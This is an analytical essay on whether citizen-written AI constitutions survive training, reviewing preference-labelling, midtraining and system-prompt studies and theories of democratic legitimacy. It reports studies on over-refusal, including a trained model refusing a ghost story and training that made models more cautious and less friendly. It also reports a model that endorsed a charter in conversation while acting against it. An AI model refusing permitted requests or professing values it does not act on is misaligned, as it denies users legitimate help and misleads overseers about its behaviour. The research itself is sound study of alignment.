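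These mistakes are stronger evidence than the successes that the constitution's wording mattered. A model might explain the moon landing correctly because of its pretraining, but an ordinary assistant would probably not refuse a request for a ghost story. If the principle caused the refusal, then the public's wording affected the model's behaviour, and so did a misreading that nobody corrected.

The examples are limited evidence because Huang and colleagues chose the prompts to bring out differences, and they give one answer from each model without reporting how often such differences occurred. They also count one answer as agreement with its principle, although it is partly an objection. When asked whether it agreed with a rule against giving information without high confidence in its validity, the model trained on the public's list agreed that accuracy mattered but objected that holding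 back or qualifying uncertain information "could limit transparency".

### What the comparison left out

Anthropic concluded in a policy memo on the exercise that public input can make "meaningful and positive differences in downstream model behavior". The bias scores give this some support, but the experiment could not show how the text produced the differences or rule out chance as the cause of the smaller ones.

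Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. Their tests cover knowledge, mathematics, stereotypes, political opinions and raters' preferences. They did not test whether the model trained on the public's constitution was easier to understand, more honest about its flaws or more accommodating to disabled users, although that constitution contains principles on all three.

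They also report no comparison of the labels that the feedback model produced under the two constitutions, so premise 3 remains untested in the case where it matters most. The principles also guided critique and revision, the first stage of training, so even a clear difference between the finished models could have come entirely from that stage. The scary-story example would look the same even if the feedback model had ignored both lists.

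The third gap is variation between training runs. Using the same random seeds removes this variation only while everything else stays equal. Once the two lists lead to a few different revisions or labels, the runs diverge, and small early differences can grow. Rewording Anthropic's list without changing its meaning would presumably also have produced a model with slightly different scores. With only one model trained on each constitution, nobody knows how large a difference in scores has to be to reflect more than this variation. To attribute the bias result to what the public wrote, researchers would need several models trained on each constitution with different seeds, and ideally a few trained on a paraphrase of Anthropic's.

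### How large a difference to expect

Small differences between the two models would be unsurprising even if the feedback model had followed every principle carefully. When one constitution replaces another, the share of labels that change is roughly the share of principles that differ multiplied by the share of labels that change when one principle replaces another.

About half the principles differed. Suppose that swapping one principle for another flips 10 per cent of the labels made under it:

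0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05

Only 5 per cent of the labels would change. Nobody measured the 10 per cent in this exercise, but a low figure is plausible because all the prompts were attempts to provoke harmful answers. If one answer helps a user break into a neighbour's wifi and the other advises against it, the second is better under a principle about law, honesty, kindness or the good of humanity, so the feedback model can apply any of the four faithfully and give the same label.

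In a dataset the size of the one from 2022, 5 per cent is about 9,100 harmlessness labels. A new constitution does not change the human comparisons on helpfulness, so the changed labels would make up just under 3 per cent of the preference model's training data. The 5 per cent is also within the range of rerun rates that Weng and colleagues measured, so replacing half a constitution would be expected to change about as many labels as asking the feedback model the same questions twice.

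Random changes in labels mostly cancel out during training, while changes caused by a principle all push the model the same way. A few thousand labels that consistently favour less frightening answers could teach a model to avoid ghost stories, but they would hardly change its average score on a broad test. We should therefore expect near-equal benchmark scores whether the feedback model followed the public's text closely or only loosely.

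### Evidence that a better labelling prompt can matter

An experiment at Google suggests that modest changes to a feedback model's instructions can visibly affect the finished model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used preference labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They tried two labelling prompts. The short one asked only which of two summaries was better. The detailed one defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a constitution might, and told the feedback model to explain its reasoning before choosing.

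Labels made with the short prompt agreed with human choices 76.1 per cent of the time, and labels made with the detailed prompt agreed 78.0 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues trained one model on each set of labels. When people compared the models' summaries, they preferred those from the model trained on the detailed-prompt labels by 59 per cent to 41, a much larger difference than the 1.9-point gap in label agreement.

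Part of that lead came from length, since people tend to favour longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the 59 per cent fell to about 55. Lee and colleagues also warn that they compared only two models and that generalising would require more experiments.

A more basic problem is that agreement measures only the net change in correct labels. When it rises by 1.9 points, more than 1.9 per cent of the labels may have changed, because some may have gone from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Two sets of labels that match human choices 76.1 and 78.0 per cent of the time could differ on anywhere from 1.9 to 45.9 per cent of the pairs. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a small gain in the quality of labels can matter a good deal, but weaker evidence that changing a small number of labels can.

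The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the detailed prompt added both definitions and a reasoning step. In separate tests on summaries, adding the definitions alone raised agreement to 77.4 per cent, and adding the reasoning step alone raised it to 77.5, so each produced most of the gain by itself. For harmless dialogue, which is closer to what constitutions cover, the detailed instructions raised agreement only from 69.4 to 70.1 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest that instructions add less here because the task is easier to understand. This fits the idea that a feedback model's judgements about harm are already largely fixed, so a constitution adds little to them.

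In another of their results, the preference model trained on labels from the short prompt predicted human choices better than the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt (77.9 per cent accuracy against 74.2), yet the summaries from the detailed prompt won. Anyone who had tested only the preference models would have picked the wrong labelling prompt.

### Which principles a trained model follows

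Huang and colleagues called for direct tests of whether models adhere to their constitutions, and Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed one in *C3AI*. They trained two copies of a version of Llama-3-8B on 11,230 conversations from a collection of harmful requests. For one copy, they drew principles at random from the 58 in Anthropic's list. For the other, they used 15 of the 58, chosen with a statistical method that groups principles by the choices they lead to and discards redundant ones. They left out critique and revision, so the principles could influence the models only through preferences between answers, which is the route at issue in the argument that public authorship is decorative.

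To measure adherence, the researchers gave the original model and the two trained copies 300 new requests. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B compared each trained model's answer with the original model's under each of the 58 principles. If training had made no difference, each trained model would win about half the time.

The copy trained on all 58 principles won 45.5 per cent of these comparisons on average, so by this measure it followed its constitution slightly less well than a model that had never been trained on it. The trained copy won 62.7 per cent on avoiding aggression and 62.0 per cent on avoiding medical advice, but only 25.7 per cent on friendliness and 23.3 per cent on showing moral awareness without sounding condescending. The most likely explanation is that training made the model more cautious, since refusals are rarely aggressive and contain no medical advice, but are not very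 friendly.

The copy trained on only 15 principles had almost the same profile as the copy trained on all 58. The two never differed by more than six points on the ten principles that the trained copies followed best or the ten they followed worst. The 15-principle copy won 63.3 per cent of comparisons on avoiding medical advice, although its constitution had no principle on the subject. On safety tests, it resisted attempts to trick it into misbehaving better than the 58-principle copy (a score of 0.679 against 0.580) and refused misuse about as well (0.688 against 0.700). Both copies scored far higher than the original model on these tests.

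Removing nearly three quarters of the constitution thus changed very little. Defenders of public authorship can reply that Kyrychenko and colleagues chose the 15 remaining principles because they represented the other 43. But a list of citizens' principles may be just as redundant, in which case many participants' contributions could be accepted and used in training without affecting the result.

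The same experiment also contains evidence against premise 3. The separate copy of Llama judged the same 300 pairs of answers under every principle. It favoured the trained model 62.7 per cent of the time under the principle on aggression but 23.3 per cent under the one on moral awareness, so at least 118 of the 300 verdicts changed with the principle. A judge that ignored the text would have given nearly the same verdicts both times. These are two of the most extreme principles in the list, and the answers came from two different models, which makes them easier to tell apart than two answers from one model. But if swapping one principle for another flipped 40 per cent of the labels instead of 10, replacing half a constitution would change 20 per cent of them.

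Kyrychenko and colleagues tested this judge on 50 questions they had written, each with one answer that fitted a particular principle. The judge picked that answer 90.0 per cent of the time when it had the matching principle, and 77.1 per cent of the time when it had a principle written for another question. The researchers attribute the second figure to principles that happened to apply to several questions. The judge may also have preferred those answers whatever principle it received.

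Eight of the ten principles that the trained models followed best discourage something, while eight of the ten they followed worst encourage something. Yet when the same researchers tested principles on recorded human choices before any training, positively worded principles had 27 per cent higher odds of matching a human's choice than negatively worded ones. The 2023 participants mostly wrote in positive terms. If this pattern holds for larger models, the public tends to express its values in the form that better predicts human preferences but is harder to teach through training.

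### Two short constitutions with different priorities

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, went further than Huang's team by training models on two constitutions with very different content. A language model drafted ten principles for each from records of what people said or chose. The first constitution, GCAI, combined people's written reasons for preferring one answer to another with their general statements about how AI should behave. The second, ICAI, came from the preferences alone. GCAI includes principles such as avoiding false or harmful information and acting impartially. ICAI is mostly about style and service, with principles such as structuring answers clearly, explaining in detail and directly answering the user's request.

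They trained a copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each list, using critique and revision and then preference labels from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The two copies scored almost the same on the kinds of benchmark that Huang's team used, with 62.4 and 62.1 per cent on MMLU and 42.3 and 42.7 per cent accuracy on BBQ. Their bias scores differed by about 0.002 or less.

Then the researchers gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, read the replies and recorded the themes in each.

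| Theme in the reply | GCAI (% of replies) | ICAI (% of replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces harm or redirects the user | 75 | 37 |
| Harmless resources and advice | 66 | 39 |
| Raises ethical considerations | 42 | 16 |
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11 | 37 |
| Discriminatory content | 0 | 6 |
| False information | 0 | 7 |

The difference in harmful suggestions, 11 per cent against 37, is more than four times its standard error, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain it. The researchers coded the replies themselves and trained only one model on each list, so a repeat of the study might produce different figures. But the model trained on the same list was safer on every theme, and none of the study's benchmarks showed gaps that large.

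Training used the same safety instructions for both lists. The template for first answers contained the instruction "Provide your best safe answer", and the template for revisions included a reminder to refuse unsafe requests. The model trained on ICAI still gave harmful or violent suggestions in more than a third of its replies. A principle in favour of directly answering the user's request probably has a large effect when the request is dangerous, since it can lead the feedback model to reward compliance.

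Before the training, 51 ordinary people read both lists, and 41 of them preferred GCAI for their own use. Everyone who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness as a reason chose it. The 51 readers saw no answers from either model, but the list most of them preferred produced the model that behaved more as they wanted. A separate group of 50 people who rated the principles one at a time showed almost no preference for either list. The participants in 2023 voted only on single statements, and these results are a reason to ask citizens about whole constitutions as well.

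The two constitutions of 2023 were much closer to each other than GCAI and ICAI are. Both discouraged harm, cruelty, discrimination and help with crime, so they would usually have favoured the same reply to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They disagreed on other subjects, such as whether an assistant should state a scientific consensus on a disputed question or admit uncertainty, and the example answers diverged on those subjects. Huang and colleagues did not count how often this happened. Bell and colleagues found the differences between their models with only 100 prompts and a list of themes. A similar count for the 2023 models, using prompts on the subjects where the two constitutions disagree, would show much more clearly what the public's half of the text changed.

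## Other ways a constitution reaches a model

Premise 2 says that a constitution acts on a model through preference labels. This leaves out critique and revision, as well as routes that developers have added since. Some train a model on documents that explain the constitution. Others put the text in the model's prompt, so it is available when the model answers. A defender of public authorship can therefore accept that feedback models ignore the wording and still deny that the text is decorative. The strength of that reply depends on how much of the text affects the model's behaviour through each route.

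### Rewriting answers

In critique and revision, the developer trains a model on answers that have been rewritten to follow a principle. Suppose a model's first draft simply recommends closing a town centre to cars. Asked to rewrite it without taking sides, a model might add the shopkeepers' objections and drop the recommendation. The principle then changes the words that the model in training learns to produce, without a feedback model choosing between two answers.

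A rewriting model can also ignore a principle. If it responds to every revision request by making the answer a little more polite and cautious, a principle written by the public has the same effect as any other. The 2022 finding that the number of principles barely affected the revisions is weak evidence that this happens.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant. Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal, tax and news information, built its Thomson models by further training open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It took the models' values from the Public AI Constitution, a text that anyone may use and modify. Three open models, given the constitution, rewrote the starting model's answers. A judge model, using criteria drawn from the constitution, discarded rewrites that were out of date, evasive or vague. Human experts edited or rewrote other answers.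 The developers then paired each revised answer with the original, marking the revision as preferred and the original as rejected.

This procedure fixes every label in advance, so a feedback model that ignores the constitution's wording can't affect the labels. Even if Premise 3 were true of all feedback models, the labels would still reflect the constitution, provided the rewriters followed it.

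A later stage of Thomson's training uses a judge model again. Experts collected contested issues from more than 100 countries, and software combined these with the constitution to write detailed policies and provocative questions. For Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, the policy forbids the model to refuse merely because the subject is sensitive, to campaign for one side, or to use words such as "barbaric". One of the questions asks for help arguing that Turkey is a barbaric country. The judge scores the model's answers, and reinforcement learning favours those with high scores.

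The doubts about feedback models apply to this judge as well, but a ban on inflammatory words leaves it much less to decide than a general call for impartiality does. However, the judge works from sentences that the people who wrote the constitution never saw, and staff reviewed only some of the generated policies. Two constitutions that expressed the same idea differently would probably yield similar policies, so this route seems to preserve a text's general meaning better than its exact wording.

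### What the Thomson tests measured

Chen and colleagues scored the models for political neutrality and for resistance to questions designed to provoke bad answers. In the table below, Snowdon is the starting model after the value training but before the later stages. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model from outside the project.

| Model | Political neutrality (%) | Adversarial testing (%) |
|---|---|---|
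| Qwen3.5-397B, the starting model | 51.5 | 95.9 |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | 85.3 | 78.8 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 97.3 | 93.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0 | 93.6 |

Neutrality rose from 51.5 in the starting model to 97.3 in Thomson, a large gain but poor evidence that this particular text caused it. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, two months before the Public AI Constitution, and scored 91.0 without it. Models can evidently reach high neutrality by other means, and comparing Thomson with its starting model doesn't show how much any other request for impartial answers would have achieved.

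Part of the value training also used no text. Before training on the rewritten answers, the developers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that separated prompts eliciting the unwanted behaviour from neutral ones, and edited the model's weights to weaken that pattern. In the small model, simpler versions of this edit produced part of the change in values on their own. Chen and colleagues do not claim complete adherence to a written constitution and call alignment with one an aspiration.

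The Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page describes the constitution as grounded in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and open to contribution and debate. But according to Silverman, in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, experts from several countries devised it. It is therefore public in the way open-source software can be, which is different from a cross-section of citizens proposing and voting on the text. Thomson is good evidence that an organisation outside the leading AI companies can train a capable model towards a constitution of its choice, but it offers little evidence about whether citizens' own principles would survive training.

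### Training on documents about the constitution

Midtraining takes place after pretraining and usually before the model learns to act as an assistant. The developer continues pretraining on documents about the values the model should have. A language model writes these documents from a short description, in many formats and for many audiences. For a principle about taking sides, they might include a news story about an assistant that set out both sides of a planning dispute, and an essay on why it did so. Developers hope the model will absorb values it can apply in situations that later training never covers. The participants' own words largely disappear because the documents paraphrase them repeatedly.

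In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. Under the clerks' charter, a crew must be skilled enough and have done fewer than three runs that week. Among the crews that qualify, the run normally goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. The charter never mentions price, and the rival motive is to hire the cheapest crew.

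The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another copy on the same amount about clerks who maximise profit. Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. The researchers tested them on cases where the charter and the lowest price conflicted, then repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive.

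| Documents in midtraining | Later examples | Choices that matched the documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both motives | 90 |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13 |
| Profit | All fit both motives | 92 |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46 |

The examples fitted both motives, so the design amounts to an inversion test. The models passed it, because identical later training produced opposite behaviour when the documents differed. This is strong evidence that a text can shape a model without any feedback model reading it.

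In the rows with 2 per cent of conflicting examples, those few examples reversed the effect of 190 million tokens, and the charter-trained model then followed the charter less and less as its preferred crew became more expensive. The model could still recall the charter's clauses and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before. An assembly that checked its work by asking the finished model about its values would miss this change.

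A public constitution will also contain principles that no later example demonstrates. Baines and colleagues imitated this by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the later examples, all of which now favoured the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for a copy midtrained on unrelated text. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with plain descriptions of models adhering to them. Citizens mostly write descriptions, so a person or model would have to turn their principles into examples for midtraining to teach them well, and in doing so would decide what the principles mean in practice.

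The effect also depended on the later training method. When Gemma 4 26B learned the task by imitating examples, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 per cent. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 per cent, and the model came to prefer the cheaper crew whether or not it had trained on the charter. When the model did reason in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoted it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

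Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, on a few model families and mainly on one simple task, and they expect that companies have better methods. A second task gave a similar result. For it, they invented "Python 4", a version of Python with odd rules such as ending each line with two semicolons, and midtrained models on documents about it. They then trained the models on examples that showed only four of the eight rules. As that training went on, the models followed the other four less often.

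Baines and colleagues summarise mixed results from earlier work. Li and colleagues found that midtraining on a model specification can shape what models learn from later training. Cho and colleagues found that constitutional midtraining helped in several settings, but less when a model had to resist active pressure. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the effects tended to disappear when models later learned to reason, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests. Another finding is that models may learn a document imperfectly when it contains negations. In Kyrychenko's experiment with preference training, by contrast, the principles that models followed best mostly discouraged something. A principle phrased as a prohibition may therefore work by one route and fail by another, so a citizens' panel would need to know which route the developer planned to use.

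### What Anthropic discloses

Claude models use Anthropic's 2026 constitution to generate explanatory material, conversations, example answers and rankings of responses for training. Only the rankings resemble preference labels. A model learns from the conversations and example answers by imitating them, as models did with revised answers in 2022, and the explanatory material is close to midtraining documents. Premise 2 therefore does not fairly describe how Anthropic now uses its constitution.

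According to Baines and colleagues, Anthropic researchers (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found that synthetic documents about the constitution improved a model's behaviour as an agent on tests outside its training, and that the effect could persist through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result was more discouraging. The two companies used different data and training recipes, and it isn't clear from the published work which difference explains the conflict.

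The form of the 2026 text suits this kind of training. Abiri observes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the text explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, in the hope that a model that understands reasons will generalise better than one trained on rules. The 2023 public exercise produced short instructions without reasons, and participants voted on them without saying why. A developer who wanted to midtrain on these instructions would have to supply the reasons.

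None of these routes helps where the developer doesn't apply the constitution, as with some of Anthropic's specialised models. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri points out that those limits came from a contract and that the constitution played no part. A constitution written by citizens would have been equally irrelevant.

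### Putting the text in the prompt

The most direct route is the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Whoever runs the model puts the constitution there, so the text is part of the model's input when it answers, and no training is involved.

*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten open models with medical ethics questions, including 400 new clinical dilemmas in which ethical principles conflict. Each model answered under four conditions: no constitution, the American Medical Association's principles, the World Health Organization's guidance on health AI, and a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on autonomy (respecting the patient's choices), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (promoting welfare) and justice (fair treatment and access).

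Without a constitution, beneficence scores on the dilemmas averaged 1.89, and they barely changed under any of the texts. Autonomy and justice scores started lower and changed most. The WHO guidance, which stresses both, had the largest effect. The table averages the published scores for nine of the models, excluding Llama-3-8B, whose scores changed very differently.

| Principle | No constitution | WHO guidance | Change |
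|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.65 | 1.79 | +0.13 |
| Non-maleficence | 1.78 | 1.82 | +0.04 |
| Beneficence | 1.90 | 1.92 | +0.03 |
| Justice | 1.37 | 1.58 | +0.21 |

Scores rose most in the areas the guidance emphasises, which is evidence that the models responded to its content. The flat beneficence scores are harder to interpret because an average of 1.89 out of 2 leaves almost no room to rise. A model that followed a principle about patients' welfare would score about the same as one that ignored it. Instructions to give welfare less weight would have distinguished the two, but none of the four conditions included them.

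The scoring may also exaggerate how much the advice changed. One criterion for justice is whether an answer considers vulnerable groups and practical barriers such as cost. A model with the WHO guidance in its prompt could score higher by adding a sentence about poorer patients without changing its recommendation.

Under the WHO guidance, Llama-3-8B's overall score on the dilemmas fell from 1.57 to 1.25, with losses on all four principles, although the same guidance slightly improved its answers to a separate set of more general ethics questions. Yang and colleagues therefore propose choosing a constitution for each model. They rule out any text that lowers a principle's score by more than 0.1, then pick the one that does best on the principle the deployer considers most important. Testing on 30 questions led to the same choice as testing on the full 400 about 90 per cent of the time.

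That would protect patients from a text that backfires, but it would let the deployer decide. If citizens had written the guidance that Llama-3-8B handled so badly, the method would discard it for that model, however fair the process that produced it. The prompt is also the least secure of the three routes, because anyone running an open model can delete or replace the text.

Yang and colleagues compared different texts but did not reword any of them, so their results can't show how much exact phrasing matters in a prompt. A model that answers from a text in its prompt might be as sensitive to layout as several of the safety judges Weng and colleagues tested, which also worked from a text in the prompt.

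### If the other routes carry the text

The reply is logically sound. A critic would now have to show that the text has little effect through any of the routes the developer uses, and the charter experiment and the medical scores are both evidence against that as a general claim.

The weakness of the reply is that the routes affect one another. A feedback model that ignores the public's text still produces labels, and those labels follow its default preferences. Suppose the public wants an assistant to give a plain recommendation on local disputes when someone asks for one, and midtraining documents train the model to do this. If the feedback model prefers balanced answers regardless of the principle's wording, each label on such a dispute pushes the model away from what it learned from the documents. In the charter experiment, 2 per cent of conflicting examples were enough to reverse the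 model's behaviour. The comparison is rough, because those models imitated the examples, and preference training usually shifts a model's stances less. But conflict is most likely on the principles where the public disagrees with the feedback model's defaults, which are also the principles that would make public authorship worthwhile.

Documents should have more influence on questions the labels don't settle. The models in the charter experiment followed their documents when later examples were consistent with either motive. A public principle might therefore matter most on subjects that no training prompt covers, though the poor results for undemonstrated clauses are a reason for caution.

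No study described here has shown any of this for a text that citizens wrote. Researchers invented the charter, professional and international bodies wrote the medical texts, and experts devised the Public AI Constitution. Huang and colleagues did train a model on the public's principles, but they used revision and preference labels together. To show that a public text can shape a model through the other routes, a developer would need to train one copy of a model on the text and another on a version with a distinctive principle reversed, then give both the same later training. The finished models would have to behave differently in situations that no training example covered. A third copy, trained on a paraphrase, would show how much of the difference comes from wording alone. Because software expands a constitution into documents and policies, participants would also need to read a sample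 of that material and confirm that it expresses what they meant.

Such an experiment no longer requires a leading AI company. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* framework lets any group write a constitution and use it to shape an open model. Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of their large model's final training run at under $450,000, and that run covered far more than values. The preference training on the constitution was a single pass through the data, so repeating it with one principle reversed should cost much less.

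## Whether participation without influence can be legitimate

If a developer ran such an experiment and found that the public's text had changed nothing in the finished model, then by premise 5 the citizens' participation would have been symbolic. This is true almost by definition if the organisers had told them that they were shaping the model. A defender of public authorship could agree that the participation was symbolic and still claim that the exercise was worth running, or even that it gave the developer some right to impose the model's rules on users. Whether that claim holds depends on why the public should have a say.

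### Reasons for giving the public a say

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate choosing the norms for an AI system from getting the system to follow them. They count constitutional training as a way of getting a system to follow norms, since moral philosophers could write the list of principles just as well as a citizens' assembly. A feedback model that ignores the list is therefore a technical failure that doesn't make the assembly any less democratic, though it can remove the reasons for holding the assembly.

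Some of those reasons are instrumental, meaning that public authorship is supposed to lead to better results. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and experts may have biases that harm groups they don't belong to. In Steingrüber and Baum's version of the claim, people with a say in the norms are better off than they would have been without one. If the text has no effect, the model behaves the same whether or not the public had a say, so its behaviour leaves nobody better off.

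Another instrumental reason for public participation is the wisdom of crowds, which is usually supported by Condorcet's jury theorem. If 1,001 people vote independently between two rules, and each has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the better one, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters influence one another, that the theorem could equally support a large panel of experts, and that it assumes a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about values that motivates democratic approaches. The vote also can't improve the labels if the feedback model ignores the text. If the model's default preferences favour the better rule 60 per cent of the time, the labels will be right 60 per cent of the time, however accurate the majority is.

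Some benefits of public authorship don't depend on the model. Participants may learn about AI, and a published text can start a wider debate. But a developer could get these benefits by holding a public debate, without telling participants that they were writing a model's rules.

The non-instrumental reasons start from disagreement. Reasonable people hold different values and nobody can prove whose are correct, so neither a company nor a panel of experts can justify imposing a rule by showing that it is right. Democratic authorship offers a political justification instead, which is that the rule may bind you because you and everyone else had a say in it. In one of Steingrüber and Baum's examples, a personal AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. If the user has no other way to get meat, the people who set those norms are coercing the user through the assistant.

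This argument favours citizens over experts only if four things are true: a model's norms can coerce people, the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, a democratic process can justify it, and experts can't prevent or justify it themselves. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four. For example, norms that everyone can accept may be too thin to govern a model. If so, someone has to add to them, and the additions don't have the public's authority. The 2023 exercise, where a statement needed about 85 per cent support in both opinion groups, is open to this objection even if the feedback model followed every principle.

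If the text has no effect, the objection applies to everything the model does. A democratic process can justify only the rules it chose. If the refusal to buy meat comes from the feedback model's own training, an assembly's vote for a list of principles can't justify it, just as a parliament's vote for one tax doesn't entitle officials to collect a different one.

### Whether AI needs this kind of justification

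All this assumes that AI systems exercise the sort of power that calls for democratic justification. Himmelreich (2022) doubts this in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, which raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI, including that the demand rests on weak grounds. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) reconstruct the reasoning in *Beyond Participatory AI*, participation takes time and money and can produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification, such as coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or a cooperative scheme that people are bound into. Himmelreich argues that AI brings none of these. Software in a court coerces people only because courts do, and its wider effects come from the structure of the society that uses it. Himmelreich still favours democratic governance of AI in a deliberative form, but not ever-broader participation.

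Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts now depend on it. They also argue that a technology's effects can't be separated from those of its society, since a developer who decides what counts as "fair" helps decide how institutions treat people. They concede that participation is expensive and propose involving representative groups instead of everyone, but they want those groups to have real power, including the power to stop a system from being built. In their view, participation has intrinsic value only on the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) also defends participation, and describes eight common sceptical arguments as "traps" that look plausible but rest on misconceptions.

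Much of the dispute over coercion is about whether to consider a single AI system or all of them together. Steingrüber and Baum hold that a user who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy meat in person, is not coerced, just as a supermarket that sells only vegan food coerces nobody. Maas and Moreno Inglés consider AI across a whole society, where people may have no alternative. For chatbots, the coercion argument therefore seems weak as long as people can choose between models with different norms.

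*Public Constitutional AI* would change that by having every powerful model in a jurisdiction train on the same constitution. If the training worked, it would remove many of the alternatives, and the public's authorship would have to justify that loss. If feedback models ignored the text, the trained models would stay as different as their developers had made them, and the constitution would neither coerce anyone nor justify coercion. It would still have cost a great deal, so Himmelreich's point about expense applies even if the rest of the argument fails.

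### Abiri's case for popular authorship

Abiri's main concern in *Public Constitutional AI* is legitimacy, which the article finds lacking in two ways. The first is opacity, meaning that people can't follow how a model reaches its decisions. A published constitution helps them understand the system as a whole but does little to explain any single answer. The second is that AI does not belong to any political community. A judge speaks for a people and answers to its criticism, whereas a company's model is built for a global market. Abiri compares Anthropic's constitution with Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions and was modelled on a supreme court but does not represent a self-governing people.

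Abiri's remedy is for a particular people to write the constitution through an hourglass-shaped process. The organisers first teach the public about AI and collect people's ideas. A small group of experts, officials and representatives then drafts the text in private, and the public ratifies the result.

How much legitimacy public participation provides when the text has no effect depends on the kind of legitimacy. Abiri distinguishes sociological legitimacy, which a power has when people see it as rightful, from normative legitimacy, which it has when it actually conforms to the beliefs and values that are supposed to justify it. Abiri writes that sociological legitimacy depends on whether citizens believe that a constitution's principles make decisions fairer, whether or not they do. A text with no effect could therefore earn as much sociological legitimacy as an effective one, at least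 until someone published tests showing that it had no effect.

Normative legitimacy is harder to keep. Popular authorship is supposed to justify the model's power, but it can't if citizens didn't write the rules that govern the model. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and asks readers to grant that the technology does what its developers claim. If premise 3 is true of a feedback model, it removes an assumption Abiri's reasoning needs, without refuting the reasoning itself.

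### When the public writes what the model already prefers

Suppose a citizens' assembly deliberates for months and writes forty principles, which the developer uses word for word in training. The finished model behaves exactly as the principles describe, and every member is pleased. A researcher then discovers that the feedback model ignored the principles. Its default preferences happened to match them, and it would have produced the same labels if the assembly had written the opposite. Do the citizens govern this model?

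One answer is that the endorsement of the assembly's members is enough. They live with rules they wrote after careful thought and would choose again, so nobody is subject to a norm the assembly rejected. Most people had no part in making the laws they live under, and few of them feel ruled by strangers because of it. If the members would change nothing about the model, it is hard to say what they have lost.

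The best reason to disagree is the philosopher Philip Pettit's argument in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019) that good results can't make a state legitimate, because a benevolent despot could deliver them and his subjects would still be at his mercy. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that American colonists had protested against, but also declared that it had full power to make laws binding them. The declaration angered the colonists because it meant they were free of the tax only by Parliament's permission.

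Pettit also imagines a state run by a committee whose every decision is acceptable to all citizens by standards they share. The committee still dominates them, because it is "not forced to meet this constraint". Citizens control it only if elections, courts, independent reviews and public protest make it hard for the committee to act otherwise. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) requires that people have an individualized, unconditioned (not dependent on anyone's goodwill) and efficacious influence that pushes government in a direction they find acceptable. In the assembly's case, the direction is acceptable but people lack this influence.

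Pettit contrasts the committee with a friend who keeps your passport at your request and returns it only at a week's notice, so that you can't fly abroad on impulse. The friend may stop you from travelling one weekend, but on terms you set, and would have acted differently if you had given different instructions. The assembly has no such control over a feedback model that ignores the constitution's wording.

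The assembly's lack of influence would show as soon as anything changed. Pettit objects to a robot ruler designed to do everything citizens wish because it couldn't keep up with changes in their interests, and because later generations would be subject to the will of whoever installed it unless they could question and replace it. Similarly, if the assembly later amended a principle, the model's behaviour would stay the same. If the developer switched to a newer feedback model with other default preferences, the behaviour would change although the assembly had not altered a word. People who endorse a model because its behaviour happens to match their principles therefore can't ensure that it will continue to do so.

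Philosophers who agree that the citizens don't govern may still disagree about who does. Pettit argues that an organisation can dominate people even when no individual in it does, because its staff may have no real choice about what they do. On this view, the developer rules even if none of its employees chose the default preferences. For Kolodny, the wrong is social inferiority between individuals. *Rule Over None II* (Kolodny 2014) denies that the case for democracy is "that it gives people what they want" and grounds it in social equality. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) quotes Kolodny's ideal as "having no other individual as master". If the default preferences came from billions of words of pretraining text, it is less clear that the citizens have a master in this sense. But the staff who pick the feedback model and decide when to release the product have a say that no citizen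 has, and an egalitarian should object to that too.

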